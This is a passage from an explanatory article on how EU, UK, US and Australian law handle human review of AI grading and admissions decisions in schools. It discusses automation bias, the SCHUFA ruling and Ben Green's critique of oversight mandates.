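- disregard or override it, and
- stop the system.

The AI Act's requirement for awareness of automation bias is modest. A company might try to meet it with a notice on the grading screen, and the experiments on warnings had mixed results. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on providers, the companies that develop AI systems, and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. They also question whether the law should require awareness or regulate the risk of bias directly. A provider can explain over-reliance in its manual, but it does not control how many essays a teacher has to mark in an evening.

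Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act has no such rule for grades or admissions.

A school that uses a high-risk system is a "deployer", and the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists its duties. The school must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use and alert the authorities if the system seems to present a serious risk, and tell students when the system helps make decisions about them.

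A school would clearly break this rule if it told teachers to approve every grade the software proposed, because the teachers would have no authority to reject any. It's less clear whether a teacher with ten seconds per essay has the "necessary support". The article sets no minimum time and leaves schools free to organise their own staff.

Schools must also keep the system's automatic logs, if they control them, for at least six months. Depending on what the logs record, a school could use them to calculate how often teachers change the AI's grades, but Article 26 does not specifically require this. Unless another law requires it to keep logs longer, a school could delete the log for an October essay in April, before the student receives a final grade and has a reason to appeal.

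### Why the high-risk duties do not apply yet

None of these high-risk duties binds schools yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including education. The amendment, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

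The high-risk rules will generally not apply to an essay grader put on the market before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly afterwards. But a grader intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A state school and a private school could therefore use similar graders under different rules, depending on whether national law treats the state school as a public authority.

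The amendment also weakened a training duty that already applies to software of every risk level. Schools previously had to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and the law explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level. A school could probably comply by offering a general course on how language models work, even though AI errors still misled the doctors who took 20 hours of such training.

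One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which would turn the Act's general requirements into specific tests. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had published only one, on how providers manage quality. The others were still being developed, so they could still include a test of whether reviewers notice planted errors. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to the state of research on automation bias.

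### When is a score itself the decision?

According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

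The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee sign every decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), narrowed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA declined to reveal how it had weighed the information, and argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision.

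The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency that could explain it would not have been the decision-maker. The court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

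Suppose a company scores 500 applicants to a selective school, and 300 of them score below 60. An admissions officer signs every letter.

| | Applicants below 60 | Rejected | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 300 | 297 (99%) | 3 |
| School B | 300 | 210 (70%) | 90 |

Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA ruling, School A's score probably counts as the decision, even though the officer signs it. The company would then need one of the three exceptions and might have to explain its scoring to applicants. School B's score is less likely to count as the decision. Neither conclusion is certain, because the court was ruling on credit and gave no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong".

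School A also has a possible defence, because a high rate of agreement doesn't prove deference. If the officer had read the files and chosen the same 297 applicants before seeing any scores, the scores would have changed nothing. The school could show this only if it had recorded those first decisions.

The ruling concerned a score that one organisation passed to another. If School A calculated the score itself, there would be no separate company to hold responsible, and the main question would be whether the officer took a real part in the decision.

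### What counts as "meaningful human involvement" in the UK?

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

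If School A were in England and its officer signed letters without considering the files, the rejections would probably count as automated. The school could usually still reject applicants this way if it told them about the decision and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. The SCHUFA ruling came after the UK had left the EU, so British courts may consider it but don't have to follow it.

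The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has been consulting on its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which interprets the new test. In an article about recruitment, the legal publisher Chambers explains that human involvement must be "active and genuine". A person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

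An officer who receives the list after the letters have gone out would fail that test. An officer who has full authority but spends only ten seconds on each of 300 files would probably fail too. But an officer who studies every file for ten minutes and still defers to the score would probably pass, although the applicants might get the same letters.

Employers often fall short of the requirement. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on automated tools without effective human oversight, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman. An ICO (2026) impact assessment also mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Neither finding is about schools.

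Under the GDPR and the UK test, a decision with real human involvement falls outside the rules on automated decisions. This gives organisations a reason to appoint a reviewer, and it gives a school that wants to avoid the safeguards an incentive to present a nominal reviewer as a genuine one. The AI Act's high-risk duties, by contrast, apply whether or not there is a reviewer.

The Joint Council for Qualifications, the UK exam boards' joint body, has a more concrete rule for coursework that counts towards school qualifications. Its guidance does not allow AI to be the only marker. A teacher must review all of the student's work and decide the mark, whatever the AI suggests. This rules out approving a mark without reading the essay, but a teacher can still see the AI's mark first and anchor on it.

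### What do American rules require?

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU AI Act, so the rules vary by state and district. Federal guidance is mostly advisory. In a July 2025 letter about using federal grants for AI, the Department of Education told schools that AI should support teachers, not replace them.

New York City's public schools have a similar rule against AI replacing educators' decisions. The rule clearly forbids software that enters grades by itself. It is harder to apply to a teacher who approves every suggested grade, because she has formally made each decision even if the software in effect determined it.

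The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, the much older federal law behind individualized education programs, is more specific. It bars schools from using any single measure as the sole criterion for deciding whether a child has a disability or what program the child needs. A school therefore could not lawfully base either decision on a software score alone, but the law does not prevent the score from influencing how the team interprets the other evidence.

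California has detailed rules on automated decisions, including those about admissions, educational credentials, suspensions and expulsions. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules cover only businesses above a certain size, so a large for-profit college may have to follow them, but a public school does not.

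Other states regulate school policies instead of individual decisions. Ohio, for example, required its school districts to adopt a policy on AI by July 2026. American courts can also step in, as the Houston ruling on teachers' value-added scores showed, but only after someone sues.

### What does Australia's framework add?

Australia's education ministers approved the *Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools* in 2023. Under its accountability principle, teachers and school leaders who use AI keep control of decisions and remain responsible for them. Schools should also test tools before using them, monitor their effects, and let the people affected question the outputs and any decisions based on them.

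The framework is guidance, not a law with penalties, and it covers generative AI. A dropout score from an ordinary statistical model could therefore fall outside it, even though a counsellor might defer to that score as readily as to a chatbot. Its advice to test tools concerns whether the software works reliably, so a school could follow it carefully and never test whether teachers notice when the software is wrong.

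From 10 December 2026, a 2024 amendment to Australia's Privacy Act requires organisations under the Act to describe in their privacy policies any computer programs that make, or substantially help to make, decisions with significant effects on people. The Act covers many private schools, while state schools mostly come under state privacy laws. A parent could learn from such a policy that software helps to select students, but not how carefully anyone checks it.

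### How do the rules compare?

| Rule | Must there be a reviewer? | Must the reviewer be competent? | Must anyone show that the review works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes, with training, authority and support | No, though the design must allow effective oversight |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not always, but people can often ask for one | Not stated in the article | No, though courts can look at how strongly people rely on a score |
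| UK data protection law | Not always, but people can ask for one | The reviewer needs authority to change the decision | No |
| UK exam boards' coursework rule | Yes, a teacher | The teacher must review all the work | No |
| US special education law | Yes, a team | Yes, for those who assess the child | No |
| California's rules for businesses | No, but real involvement takes a decision out of the rules | Yes, and with authority to change the decision | No |
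| New York City's rule on educators' decisions | Yes, an educator | Not specified in the rule itself | No |
| Australian framework | Yes, teachers and school leaders | Not tested | No, though schools should test the tools |

A school can fairly easily use a name on a form to show that a reviewer exists and a certificate to show that the reviewer has had training. To show that the review works, it would need something like the tests with planted errors described earlier. Regulators may have avoided requiring this because the evidence on what works is so limited. Testing staff on every product it buys would also be expensive for a small school.

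### Can a rule about reviewers make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials could disregard the software, and some required "meaningful" human input.

He argues that the policies assume people can recognise and correct an algorithm's errors, when the evidence suggests that they mostly cannot. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because people expect someone to catch the errors. It also lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the employee who approved the output.

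Suppose a school board is considering software that gets 20 of every 100 grades wrong, while its teachers get 8 wrong without it. The board would reject it on those figures alone, but the vendor says a teacher will review every grade, and the board approves the software on the assumption that the review will work. If teachers corrected all 20 errors, students would be better off than before. If they correct only half, grading gets worse, with 10 wrong grades instead of 8, plus any right grades that teachers change to wrong ones.

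Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, says in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is overseeing it.

Green would require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review the case, and the algorithm would need democratic approval. For the school board, this might mean a trial in which teachers review grades with known errors, followed by a public vote on the results.

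Present evidence does not support the claim that people in schools cannot oversee algorithms. The Greek teachers corrected about half of the error in an overly harsh AI grade, although that grade was unusually easy to check. The argument requires only that reviewers catch fewer errors than the software's buyers expect. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured what school boards expect.

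The objection also applies less to the AI Act than to a policy that relies on oversight alone. Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, use suitable data and meet accuracy requirements, so a teacher's review would not make an inaccurate AI grader lawful. Article 14 is meant to deal with the risks that remain.

### What a reviewer can still do

A reviewer who misses many errors can still be useful. A teacher may know something that is missing from the software's data, such as the surgery that explains a student's absences, and somebody needs the authority to act on that knowledge.

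People also need someone to appeal to. An appeal tests an output better than routine review does, since the student has a specific complaint and often brings new evidence, such as earlier drafts of an essay. The person who hears the appeal can spend an hour on a case that a routine reviewer might check in a minute. For this to work, that person needs the independence missing at Adelphi and the access to the software's workings missing in Houston.

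But appeals correct only the mistakes that people complain about. Suppose 10 grades are wrong and 5 of them are too high. The students who received those 5 have no reason to object. If 2 of the other 5 students appeal and both succeed, 8 wrong grades remain. Families who know the procedure and have time to use it will probably appeal more often, so a school that relies on appeals may correct errors unevenly.

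A named reviewer also gives parents a person who must answer for a decision, since software cannot. But blaming that person for an error is fair only if they had a realistic chance to catch it.

These benefits are compatible with Green's objection to treating oversight as a safeguard without evidence that it works. A district could keep a proper appeals procedure and teachers' power to overrule the software, while still requiring the software to be accurate enough without relying on teachers to catch its errors.
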